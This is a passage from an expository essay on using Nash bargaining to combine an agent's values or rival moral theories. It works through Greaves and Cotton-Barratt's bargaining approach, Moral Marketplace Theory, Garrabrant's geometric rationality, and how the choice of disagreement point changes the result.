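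Bill and Jack's numbers are enough to follow the proof. Every feasible trade lies on or below the straight line from (24, 0) to (0, 10), which passes through the Nash trade at (12, 5). Suppose every point on or below that line were feasible. Bill's maximum would be 24 and Jack's 10, so the axiom would require at least 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack, and only (12, 5) provides both. By independence, (12, 5) must remain the answer when we remove the trades that aren't really available.

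The floor leaves out what a component might gain when another one chooses. de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, gives a feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The Nash rule picks (1, 1), which gives the first party half of its maximum, its floor. A random draw to decide which party chooses would give the first party 1.5 on average. It would get 2 if it won and 1 if it lost, because the second party would also choose (1, 1).

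Other bargaining rules also guarantee each party a minimum. With equal weights, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party at least as much as it would expect from a random draw in which losers get nothing. So does the rule in *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025), which gives each of n parties 1/n of its maximum and divides what remains equally. But the result of dividing the remainder equally depends on the units, so that rule is not scale invariant.

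Far fewer rules meet the equal-weight floor if the agent chooses whichever outcome scores highest. In *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) study the division of goods that can't be split. They require only a looser version of the floor, in which a party may fall short of its share by up to k goods, for any fixed k. Even then, the product is the only continuous and strictly increasing score that guarantees this looser floor, apart from scores that rank outcomes in the same order.

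The proof uses a large number of identical goods, so that k of them hardly matter. It shows that the score can't rise if the ratios of new gains to old gains add up to the number of parties, as they do when one gain is multiplied by 1.01 and another by 0.99. A long series of even smaller changes amounts to multiplying one gain by some number and dividing another by the same number. Neither that change nor its reverse can raise the score, so the score must stay the same, which means it depends only on the product of the gains. *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (2015) has a similar result for a divisible cake, but only for rules that add up some function of each party's utility.

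I find this the best argument for multiplying. Each of Nash's axioms can be disputed, but an agent that wants to guarantee each component a minimum and also maximize something has very few rules to choose from.

### Small weights and single options

The geometric mean guarantees each component a share of its largest possible gain equal to its weight, so a component with a weight of one in a million is sure to get only a millionth of that gain. That is 20,000 galaxies if the agent is dividing up 20 billion, but about a seventieth of a second if it is dividing up a four-hour evening. A badly placed disagreement point can also reduce the largest possible gain, which lowers the guaranteed minimum too.

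Without lotteries, a component can fall far below its floor. Suppose two equally weighted components face just two options, with gains of (100, 0.5) and (5, 5). The products are 50 and 25, so the Nash rule picks the first option. The second component gets 0.5, a tenth of its maximum and well below its floor of 2.5. If the agent can randomize, the best lottery gives the first option a probability of about 0.53. The expected gains are then about 55.3 and 2.6, so both components are above their floors, but only in expectation.

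The shortfall can be as large as we like. In an example from Peitler, each of two parties could get 1 under some option, but every option leaves at least one of them with x or less, where x is below 1. Without lotteries, the Nash rule gives one party 1 and the other x, even if x is 0.001. With lotteries, each gets (1 + x)/2, which is more than half.

Without lotteries, an equally weighted component has much less protection. The rule will cut its gain to a tenth if that multiplies another component's gain by more than ten. The loss is smaller when a decision has many separate parts. Celine and colleagues note that when parties divide indivisible goods by maximizing the product of their gains, each ends up at most one good short of its equal share, provided that some division gives everyone something.

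### Trivial concerns

Suppose an agent with a toothache is choosing between a good dentist and a bad one. Neither dentist does anything for the agent's love of music, so music's gain is zero either way. The product of the gains is therefore zero for both dentists, and the rule ranks them equally. The obvious remedy is to leave music out of the calculation, as *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) does with parties who have nothing to gain.

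A problem arises if one of the dentists has a radio in the waiting room. Suppose this dentist is half as good for the agent's teeth as the other. The music component can now gain a little, and because of scale invariance, the size of that gain doesn't affect the choice. If we scale each component's maximum gain to 1 and list health first, the better dentist gives (1, 0) and the one with the radio gives (0.5, 1). With equal weights, the Nash rule picks the dentist with the radio, even if lotteries are allowed.

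Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, defend scale invariance when drivers compete for space in a fast highway lane. If the system gave priority to whoever reported the most urgent need, drivers would exaggerate. But they accept that in a one-off decision the Nash rule ignores many real differences in urgency and allocates the space at random, so a driver rushing to hospital would get the same chance as one who is late for lunch. They recommend multiplying the drivers' average results over many days, so that an urgent day counts for more than the same driver's ordinary days.

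The usual reply to the objection is that the weights should reflect importance. If health has a weight of 0.9 and music 0.1, and lotteries are available, the agent goes to the better dentist with probability 0.8. That is an improvement, but the agent still goes to the worse dentist a fifth of the time because that one has a radio. Without lotteries, the weights don't help at all. The better dentist gives music a value of zero, so the agent chooses the dentist with the radio whenever music has any positive weight.

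Fixed weights also don't adjust when the stakes change. On another day the dental problem might be a slight stain, while a loud job threatens the agent's hearing and therefore all its future enjoyment of music. Health would still have nine times the weight of music.

With a weighted sum in any sensible unit, the agent would always choose the better dentist. The agent knows that a radio matters less than a tooth, so it can compare the sizes of the two gains. By Shilov and colleagues' result, an agent that can do this should use a weighted sum. The product makes more sense when the gains can't be compared, as may be true of two moral theories that measure value in entirely different ways.

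## Proposals to treat one agent's values as bargainers

Philosophers have developed the idea of bargaining within one agent mostly for rival moral theories, which may be the hardest components of value to compare. Someone who half-believes utilitarianism and half-believes an ethics of individual rights still has to decide where to give money and whether to eat meat. The Nash rule could settle such questions, but some of the inputs it needs are missing.

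If Bill and Jack fail to agree on a trade, each keeps his own possessions, so that outcome is the disagreement point. Two theories in one person's head have no possessions and don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if talks broke down or which side bargains better. The agent has to choose the disagreement point and the weights, and both choices affect the answer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, concede that theories bargain only metaphorically, and they look for a disagreement point that makes the rule give satisfactory advice. The agent therefore needs some idea of what good advice looks like before setting up the rule, which makes it a less independent guide than it was for Nash.

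An older model of the same kind is a parliament in which delegates represent moral theories, with more delegates for the more credible ones. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this model. But delegates can both bargain and vote, and the model alone doesn't determine what they would decide. The bargaining models replace the voting with a formula.

### Credences as exponents

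An agent's *credence* in a moral theory is its degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the theory is true. An option's *choiceworthiness* under a theory is how strongly that theory recommends it. The best-known way to act under moral uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of the option's choiceworthiness under each theory, weighted by the agent's credence in that theory. This sum requires a common unit of choiceworthiness across theories.

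A cruder method is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. It needs no common unit, but it doesn't account for how much is at stake. Suppose someone has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly prefers the taste of meat. This method permits eating meat, although the person would lose almost nothing by going without it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the credences as exponents. With two theories, the agent maximizes

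(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where p₁ is the credence in the first theory, u₁ is the option's choiceworthiness according to that theory, and d₁ is the choiceworthiness of the disagreement point. This is the weighted Nash rule. For the fallback they consider, among others, the worst available result for each theory, a lottery over the theories' favourite options, and doing nothing.

In one of their examples, three options give the two theories gains of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the agent can also use lotteries. The Nash rule picks the middle option for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7. So does expected choiceworthiness, if we treat the gains as sharing a unit. Outside that range, the two methods differ. At a credence of 0.8, the first option has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.8 and the middle option 0.7, so the agent takes the first option and the second theory's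 gain is zero. The Nash rule picks a lottery with a one-third chance of the first option and a two-thirds chance of the middle option, which gives the second theory an expected gain of about 0.47.

The two methods agree so much here because both theories' scores run from 0 to 1. An agent with no common unit can create one this way, by rescaling each theory's scores so that every theory has the same spread between its best and worst options, or the same variance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat expected choiceworthiness with this rescaling as the serious rival to bargaining. It also handles incomparable theories, so the Nash rule isn't better merely because it needs no common unit.

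Cotton-Barratt and Greaves have changed their verdict on bargaining. In the 2019 draft they tentatively rank it below at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, mainly because the rule's advice can change when the agent treats one large decision as several small ones, and because it ranks a gamble between extremes equal to a sure compromise with the same expected gains. They think anyone who disagrees will most likely do so because bargaining resists domination by improbable theories. The abstract of a later working-paper version, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2023), also concludes that expected choiceworthiness is superior, but the article published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024 does not. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) quotes the article's conclusion that bargaining isn't obviously superior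 but "neither is it clearly inferior". The published article therefore leaves the comparison open, and citations of the paper as a rejection of bargaining rely on a draft.

### A marketplace of theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues start with the case of Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They find it intuitive that she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, and they point out that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy appears to divide very large sums in roughly this way.

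Maximizing expected choiceworthiness rarely leads to a split budget. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which each percent of her budget does 5 units of good if spent on deworming and 1 if spent on soup, and 40% in a theory with those values reversed. If she spends d% on deworming and the rest on soup, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d. This increases with d, so she should spend everything on deworming, just as the larger component took the whole of the linear budget.

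Their alternative, Moral Marketplace Theory, gives each moral theory an imaginary representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. If they reach no contract, each spends its share on whatever its theory ranks highest, and this is the disagreement point. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) had already proposed internal bargaining with resources divided by credence, and Lloyd had set out a related theory in terms of property rights.

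In Jane's case the representatives have nothing to offer each other, so 60% goes to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. The model becomes more interesting when the causes conflict. Suppose Jane is instead torn equally between total utilitarianism, on which adding happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people wrongs them. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to each, the scores are

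- total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Under a simple proportional split, the representatives spend half the money on fertility and half on contraception. The effects cancel, so all the money is wasted and the result scores 0 under both theories. If all the money goes to nets, the result scores 3 under both. The product of the gains is then 9, higher than for any other division of the money, so the representatives agree to fund nets.

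The marketplace uses the symmetric Nash rule, so credences affect the outcome through ownership rather than through exponents. If Jane's credences were 60% for total utilitarianism and 40% for anti-natalism, the scores without a contract would be 2 and −2. Funding only nets would give the utilitarian representative a gain of 1 and the anti-natalist a gain of 5. The product of the gains is larger if about 12% of the money goes to fertility and the rest to nets, which gives gains of about 1.8 and 3.4. If Nash bargaining instead used the same credences as exponents and each theory's worst result as the fallback, all the money would still go to nets, as it would for any credence in utilitarianism between 35% and 65%.

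Many moral choices involve nothing that can be divided. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the agent's credence in that representative's view, and the winner decides. Representatives can make contracts before the draw. In their example, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and a flood is coming. The agent can use bricks to block either shaft and save every animal in it, or leave both shafts open, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. Splitting the bricks to block each shaft partly would kill them all. The agent has equal credence in Peter Singer's view, on which each animal counts for 1, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe.

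The draw would be worth an average of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving both shafts alone is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives agree to it before the draw. (Kaczmarek and colleagues list 16 and 8, which doesn't fit the number of survivors, but the representatives would still agree.) Dividing the bricks in proportion to credence would have been the worst option on both views.

Sometimes no contract is possible. Suppose an agent has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in one that forbids it. The lottery then gives a 10% chance that the agent pushes him. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The paper offers a second version in which the agent does whatever the lottery was most likely to select. This avoids the gamble, but when two theories disagree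 over two options and can't trade, the agent follows the theory with the higher credence.

Another case concerns how much morality can demand. George has savings for a dream car and some credence in Singer's view that he should send the money to a malaria charity. His other theory permits him to give the money or buy the car. Under expected choiceworthiness, even a small credence in Singer's view can require George to give everything, because giving isn't wrong on either theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues hold that George may give it all, or give only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view and buy the car with the rest, and they count this latitude as a merit. But the Pareto condition they adopt rules out an option if another is better for one party and no worse for any other. Giving everything is better on Singer's view and no worse on the permissive one, so the condition seems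 to require it. They allow George to give less only by adding a separate stipulation.

### Low credence and enormous stakes

Neither model requires us to compare units of choiceworthiness across theories, because the Nash rule is scale invariant and a contract only needs to be better than no contract by each party's own standard. If we multiply anti-natalism's scores by ten in Jane's problem, nets still come out best.

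The bargaining approach still requires a utility function for each moral theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory ranks lotteries consistently enough to have one, but acknowledge that some don't. For example, a strict deontology that only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden is hard to represent this way. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness has the same difficulty, and also requires a common unit for comparing value across theories.

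Scale invariance also blocks the most familiar route to *fanaticism*, in which a theory that the agent barely believes determines the decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism (2023)* identifies this as a fault of expected choiceworthiness and considers replacing it with rules for combining people's welfare. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer, but about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, more than a billion for each human. A credence far below 1% that insects can suffer is enough for expected choiceworthiness to favor spending nearly all her time and money on them.

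Suppose Heiyau's credence is 1% and she is dividing a budget between insects and ordinary charity. Returns are linear, and the fallback is to spend nothing. The weighted product gives insects 1% of the budget, even if there are a hundred billion times as many of them, because the larger number only changes the units. In the marketplace, the insect representative owns 1% of the budget and can spend no more than that without a contract.

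The rule can still reflect differences in stakes within each theory. One decision can matter far more than another by a theory's own standard, and if the agent bargains over both together, the rule tends to follow each theory on the decision that matters more by that standard. But the rule can't reflect the possibility that everything matters more on one theory than on another. That is a loss only if such comparisons between theories are meaningful.

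Fanaticism can return if the disagreement point is badly placed. Suppose the ordinary theory values spending the whole budget on ordinary charity 1 unit more than spending it all on insects. Suppose also that its disagreement point is moved down to 200 units below the result of spending everything on insects, while the insect theory's stays where it was. Giving the entire budget to insects then reduces the ordinary theory's gain from 201 to 200, or by about half a percent. Even when the ordinary theory has a weight of 0.99, that loss matters less than the insect theory's gain, so the Nash rule gives insects everything. With these credences, it does so whenever the ordinary theory's disagreement point is more than 99 units below the result of spending everything on insects. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition, which holds when the disagreement point is disastrous for the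 credible theory but only poor for the improbable one. They leave open whether real cases meet it.

The marketplace prevents this, since the ordinary representative can always refuse a contract and spend its 99% of the budget. But its Nash rule is symmetric, so when a contract benefits both sides, the rule gives a theory with 1% credence the same weight in dividing the gains from trade as one with 99%.

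It isn't clear that an agent should want complete protection from improbable theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that someone nearly certain of consequentialism might reasonably refuse to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because they still give some credence to a right not to be killed. A rule that ignored every improbable theory would remove that reason to refuse.

### Geometric rationality

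Moral theories are one kind of component. Scott Garrabrant applies the same arithmetic to people, beliefs and parts of the self. For example, an agent might be two-thirds committed to saving the world and one-third committed to video games. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) uses its title as the name for a family of methods that tend to maximize a *geometric expectation*. The family includes Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, which sizes bets to maximize the geometric expectation of wealth.

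An ordinary expectation multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results. A geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies them:

G(x) = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ.

A fair coin that pays 4 or 9 has an ordinary expectation of 6.5 and a geometric expectation of 6. The weighted Nash product is a geometric expectation with the weights in place of the probabilities. Maximizing it is the same as maximizing the ordinary expectation of the logarithm.

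The proposal's distinctive feature is that the agent first takes an ordinary expectation over its uncertainty about the world, separately for each component, and then takes a geometric expectation over the components. An example that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use for another purpose shows why the order matters. It has two equally likely states of the world and two equally weighted components.

| Option | First component, by state | Second component, by state | Ordinary average throughout | Geometric average throughout | Ordinary over states, geometric over components |
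|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| b | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both options contain two 2s and two 1s, so applying one kind of average throughout can't distinguish them. Using both kinds favours option a, where each component has an expected value of 1.5. A component's higher value in one state makes up for its lower value in the other, but one component's gain can't fully make up for another's loss.

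An agent that took geometric averages over both states and components would be maximizing the expectation of a logarithm, which is standard expected utility. Combining arithmetic averages over states with geometric averages over components breaks with the standard theory, because the agent can then prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes. Garrabrant accepts this and rejects the independence axiom, one of the four behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Choosing a different bargaining rule does not necessarily avoid the conflict. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation (2026)* proves that no ranking of lotteries can satisfy the paper's rationality condition and also agree with either the Nash rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

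### Where the largest sum and the best minimum meet

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, argues for the Nash rule by a route that uses none of Nash's conditions. Imagine choosing for a group without knowing which member you will turn out to be. A utilitarian maximizes the average utility, weighted by the chance of being each person. An egalitarian, in Garrabrant's sense, maximizes the utility of the worst-off person. (A commenter objected that this is really the decision rule in John Rawls's theory of justice, and that its claim to the name is disputed.)

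The utilitarian and egalitarian rules both depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. Garrabrant illustrates the problem with two *Sesame Street* characters. If Cookie Monster's scale assigns an enormous number to every cookie, the utilitarian rule devotes nearly everything to cookies. If Oscar the Grouch's scale runs only from zero to a tiny fraction, the egalitarian rule devotes nearly everything to Oscar. The utilitarian rule also needs the probabilities, and the egalitarian rule needs a zero point for each person. Garrabrant takes these as given and asks what to do about the units.

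Some choice of units makes the two rules agree, and they then select the Nash bargaining outcome. The proof assumes that lotteries are available and that everyone can gain at once.

First find the Nash outcome, which we can do in any units. Then rescale each person's utility so that everyone's gain at that outcome is exactly 1. The inequality behind the floor guarantee had each person's gain at the Nash outcome as a divisor. Those divisors are now all 1, so it reads

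w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ ≤ 1,

where the h's are the gains at any other feasible outcome. The weighted sum at the Nash outcome is 1, so no feasible outcome has a larger sum. If some outcome gave everyone more than 1, its weighted sum would also be more than 1, which is impossible. So no outcome has a larger minimum either.

Bill and Jack's trade passes this test. In units that make it (1, 1), we already know that no trade has a larger sum. None has a larger minimum either. For example, the trade with gains of 14 and 4 leaves Jack with only 0.8 in these units. The utilitarian rule can produce a tie, though. In the linear budget with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rescaled weighted sum is 1 for every way of spending the whole budget, so the utilitarian rule allows the Nash split but only the egalitarian rule singles it out.

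Garrabrant originally claimed that the rescaling was also essentially unique. In the comments, Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that the proof didn't rule out other outcomes with the same property. Garrabrant agreed, corrected the post and supplied a counterexample with three equally weighted people. The first person's utility can be at most 1, and the other two have utilities b and c, limited by b² + c² ≤ 1. The Nash rule gives b and c the same value, about 0.71.

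But suppose b = 0.6 and c = 0.8, and we multiply the first person's utility by 0.1, the second's by 0.6 and the third's by 0.8. The rescaled utilities are 0.1, 0.36 and 0.64, and their total of 1.1 is the largest possible. The first person's scale is now so small that they are the worst off even at their maximum utility. Nobody can raise the minimum, so the egalitarian rule doesn't settle how much the other two get. Both rules therefore accept an outcome that isn't Nash's.

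The outcome is again unique if everyone must also end up with the same rescaled utility, which can be set to 1. If such an outcome has the largest weighted sum, no other outcome's weighted sum exceeds 1. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so no other outcome's geometric mean exceeds 1 either. This outcome's geometric mean is exactly 1, so it is the Nash outcome, which is unique. The agent may still have several ways of producing it.

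The theorem helps an agent that has weights and a fallback but no units for comparing its components. It doesn't help an agent that can already compare them, like the one choosing a dentist, because it derives its units from the Nash outcome. It is also harder to apply to values than to people. The weights on people can be understood as the chance of turning out to be each person, but it is harder to say what the chance of turning out to be one's own love of music would be. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that even people don't have utility functions, and that assigning them is an act of modelling. This objection applies more strongly to a person's separate concerns.

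### From compromises back to weights

Later writers have developed Garrabrant's idea under the name *geometric utilitarianism*, which ranks outcomes by a weighted geometric mean of utilities. One of the main results is that we can start with an outcome and find the weights, whereas Nash's result goes from weights to an outcome.

Every point on the Pareto frontier where all components gain maximizes some weighted product of the gains. Because the feasible set is convex, the point also maximizes some weighted sum of the gains. Each exponent in the product is the component's weight in that sum times its gain at the point, rescaled so that the exponents add to 1. If all the exponents are positive, no other point ties for the largest product. For example, on the curved frontier b² + c² = 1, where b and c are the gains, the sum 0.6b + 0.8c is largest at (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each weight by its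 gain gives exponents of 0.36 and 0.64, and the product b^0.36 × c^0.64 is largest at the same point.

When two components share a budget with linear returns, a weighted product with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 selects a 70 to 30 split, which no weights in a sum can single out. The split also changes smoothly with the weights under the product. Moving from weights of 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 shifts 2% of the budget under the product and all of it under the sum. This matters for an agent whose credences drift a little from week to week.

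By the same result, a person who divides time between work, family and music without wasting any is maximizing a weighted geometric mean for some set of weights, even if music gets only two minutes a year. This limits what anyone can infer from a compromise that looks sensible. The rule restricts an agent only if the agent fixes the weights and the fallback before seeing which compromise they produce.

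## Choosing the disagreement point

Changing the disagreement point can change the Nash rule's result even when the weights and the possible divisions stay the same. Suppose two equally weighted components divide 1 unit of some resource, and each component's utility is the amount it gets. If the disagreement point is (0, 0), the rule gives each of them 0.5. If the first component would have 0.4 without an agreement and the second would have nothing, the rule gives them 0.7 and 0.3. If failing to agree would be a disaster for the first component, with a utility of −9, and the second would still have nothing, the first gets nothing and the second gets the whole unit.

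In a problem like this, the rule gives each component its fallback and then divides the rest in proportion to the weights, as far as it can. With fallbacks of d₁ and d₂, the first component gets

d₁ + w₁(1 − d₁ − d₂).

With equal weights and a disagreement point of (0.4, 0), the first component gets 0.4 plus half of the remaining 0.6, or 0.7. For (−9, 0), the same calculation gives −9 plus half of 10, or −4. The first component can't receive a negative amount of the resource, so it gets 0, as it would with any fallback of −1 or lower.

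The floor guarantee holds even here. The first component can gain at most 10, by going from −9 to 1, so it is guaranteed a gain of at least 5. It gains 9, by going from −9 to 0. A component can therefore gain far more than its floor and still get none of what the agent is dividing.

### When the fallback outweighs the weights

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an exact condition for this kind of result. Suppose the first component prefers option A, the second prefers option B, and the agent can choose either one or any lottery between them. The Nash rule picks B outright if

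w₂/w₁ > [(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) / (u₁(B) − d₁)] × [(u₂(B) − d₂) / (u₂(B) − u₂(A))].

This condition follows from the logarithmic form of the rule. If the agent starts at B and shifts a small probability t to A, the first component's gain grows by the fraction t(u₁(A) − u₁(B))/(u₁(B) − d₁), and the second's shrinks by the fraction t(u₂(B) − u₂(A))/(u₂(B) − d₂). The agent should stay at B if w₂ times the second fraction is larger than w₁ times the first, and rearranging this inequality gives the condition.

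In the example, A gives the whole unit to the first component and B gives it to the second. With a fallback of (−9, 0), the first bracket is 1/9 and the second is 1. The second component therefore gets the whole unit once w₂/w₁ exceeds 1/9, that is, when its weight exceeds 10%, so the first component would get nothing even with 89% of the weight.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt remark that a component in this situation has "a very weak bargaining position", but add that this explanation won't comfort anyone who already thought the result was wrong. The remark fairly describes bargaining between people. Someone who faces ruin without a deal will accept a bad one, and a theory that predicts negotiations should reflect this. But when the parties are moral theories in one person's head, nobody faces ruin, and the agent chose the −9.

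A mistake about the fallback doesn't change the choice if it moves the fallback straight towards the chosen outcome or straight away from it, because all the gains then shrink or grow by the same proportion. With equal weights, for example, (−9, −9) gives the same even split as (0, 0). The agent therefore needs to know how the components' losses from disagreement compare, each in its own units, more than how large they are.

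With unequal weights, though, (−9, −9) is not on the same line as (0, 0), and using it as the fallback hurts the component with the smaller weight. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 split the value in those proportions if the fallback is (0, 0), but give the first component everything if it is (−9, −9). This happens because a logarithm is nearly straight far from zero. When every component is far above its fallback, another unit of utility adds about the same amount to a component's log gain anywhere on the frontier. The Nash rule then behaves like a weighted sum, with each multiplier equal to the component's weight divided by its distance from the fallback. An agent that picks a catastrophic disagreement point as a precaution therefore loses most of the protection it wanted from the rule.

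### The worst available outcomes

One candidate sets each component's fallback at the lowest utility that any option would give it, which requires only the options and the utility functions. The resulting point may be unreachable, since the worst outcome for one component is often the best for another, but the calculation works anyway.

With this fallback, agreement is always possible, because a lottery that gives every option some chance is better than the worst outcome for every component that isn't indifferent between all the options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also prove that when two theories disagree over only two options, the rule picks each theory's preferred option with a probability equal to that theory's weight. That seems a reasonable default for a direct conflict.

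The trouble comes from options that nobody would choose. In their example, Abdullah runs a grant programme and has four applications. He is undecided between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The table gives each application's score on both views and, if the views have equal weight, the product of its gains over each of two fallbacks.

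| Application | All-species view | Humans-only view | Product of gains from (10, 0) | Product of gains from (−50, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease that affects mostly humans but also harms some animals | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 | below the fallback | 0 |

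Without the rat experiments, the worst scores are 10 on the all-species view and 0 on the humans-only view. With (10, 0) as the disagreement point, the Nash rule picks disease eradication, and no lottery does better. Adding the rat application lowers the worst score on the all-species view to −50, and the rule switches to cash transfers. The application is no better than any other on either view and worse than each on at least one, so Abdullah was never going to fund it. Its only effect is to switch the choice to one that scores 5 points lower on the all-species view, and it does so because the experiments score so badly on that view.

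The size of the effect depends on how bad the application is. If the rat experiments scored −30 or better on the all-species view, Abdullah would still fund disease eradication. Between −30 and −40 he would use a lottery, and below −40 he would fund cash transfers.

Nash's independence condition doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the disagreement point stays fixed as options are added or removed. Expected choiceworthiness has the same weakness if the agent rescales each theory's scores to run from 0 at its worst option to 1 at its best. With equal credences, disease eradication leads cash transfers 1.4 to 1 before the rat application arrives and trails about 1.83 to 1.86 afterwards.

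### The worst outcomes on the frontier

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the disagreement point at each component's lowest utility on the Pareto frontier, which excludes dominated options. In Abdullah's case, the disagreement point is then (10, 0) whether or not anyone applies to experiment on rats, and he funds disease eradication. They see this as a reason to prefer the frontier version, and note that rescaling by the range or variance along the frontier would fix expected choiceworthiness in the same way.

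The repair covers only dominated options, so removing an option on the frontier can still change the result. Suppose the applicants for cash transfers withdraw. Abdullah wasn't going to fund them, but cash transfers had the lowest all-species score on the frontier, so the fallback rises from (10, 0) to (15, 0) without them. The rule now selects a coin toss between disease eradication and vegan leaflets, which raises the average score by 2.5 points on the all-species view and lowers it by 4.5 on the humans-only view.

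An option can also be on the frontier and still be very bad for one component. In the earlier division of 1 unit, suppose there is also an option worth −9 to the first component and 1.01 to the second. Nothing dominates it, because every other option gives the second component at most 1. The frontier-based fallback is then (−9, 0). As before, this fallback lets the second component take the whole unit with slightly more than 10% of the weight, even though the agent doesn't choose the added option.

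### A lottery between dictators

A third candidate is each component's expected value if the agent drew one component at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and chose the option that ranks highest on that component. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the random dictator point.

This disagreement point limits the damage from extreme options, since an option counts only if it is some component's favourite, and then only in proportion to that component's weight. In the last example, suppose the second component has a weight of 10% and its favourite option is worth −9 to the first. The first component's expected utility from the draw is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9), or 0, and the second's is about 0.1. The Nash rule then gives the first component about 0.81 of the unit, whereas it would get nothing with the frontier-based fallback.

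In Abdullah's case, an equal draw between vegan leaflets and cash transfers gives a disagreement point of (15, 5). Disease eradication, at (15, 9), gives the all-species view no more than the draw does, so the rule selects it with probability 7/9 and the leaflets with probability 2/9. The average is about (16.1, 7), which is better for both views than the draw.

The draw has weaknesses too. If a component has several equally ranked favourites, the disagreement point isn't well defined, because those options may differ a great deal for the other components. In a straight conflict, the draw is already on the frontier, so no outcome improves on it for every component and bargaining adds nothing to the lottery. That matters less when the agent is dividing money with linear returns, because it can replace the lottery with a split that has the same expected utilities.

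The weights also enter the calculation twice, once in the draw and again as exponents. A component with little weight therefore starts from a low fallback and has little influence over how the gains are divided. The agent could instead use equal exponents, on the grounds that the draw already reflects the weights.

### Doing nothing

The candidates so far all depend on the list of options. The agent could instead use a disagreement point that doesn't, such as what would happen if it did nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention the option that is best on non-moral grounds, which is probably close to what many people would do if they stopped thinking about ethics.

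Fixing the disagreement point at the agent's starting point fully restores Nash's independence condition, because neither rejected grant applications nor an option worth −9 to the first component can move it. If the disagreement point in the division problem is (0, 0), the rule excludes the −9 option for leaving the first component worse off than that, and the option has no other effect. This disagreement point is also the easiest to explain, since it requires every component to end up better off than if the agent had done nothing.

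That requirement in effect gives each component a veto. In Jane's donation problem from Kaczmarek and colleagues, fertility treatment scores 10 for total utilitarianism and −10 for anti-natalism, contraception reverses those scores, malaria nets score 3 for both, and keeping the money scores 0 for both. Anti-natalism's score falls below 0 if more than 3/13 of the money, about 23%, goes to fertility treatment and the rest to nets. So even if Jane were 99% confident in total utilitarianism, the Nash rule would give fertility treatment only about 22% of the money. A component that ranked inaction highest would be even more restrictive, because no outcome could improve on the fallback for it.

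Agents also have to decide what counts as inaction. For a patient who takes a daily pill, the status quo is to go on taking it, but doing nothing means stopping. A component that favours the pill would have a much stronger bargaining position if the disagreement point were taking the pill than if it were stopping.

### Shares of the resources

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from ownership, so the fallback is what happens if each theory's representative spends its own share of the money as it likes. The comparison with a market justifies this fallback without appealing to its results, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judge a fallback by the advice it leads to. But the comparison assumes that a theory with 20% credence should control 20% of the money, and someone who prefers another method for dealing with moral uncertainty will want an argument for that assumption.

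When Jane's credences are equal, the fallback is (0, 0), the same as if she had kept her money, because the spending on fertility treatment and contraception cancels out. The philosopher Derek Parfit called situations like this Each-We Dilemmas. Each representative does the best it can for its own theory, whatever the other does, but the result is worse on both theories than if all the money had gone to nets.

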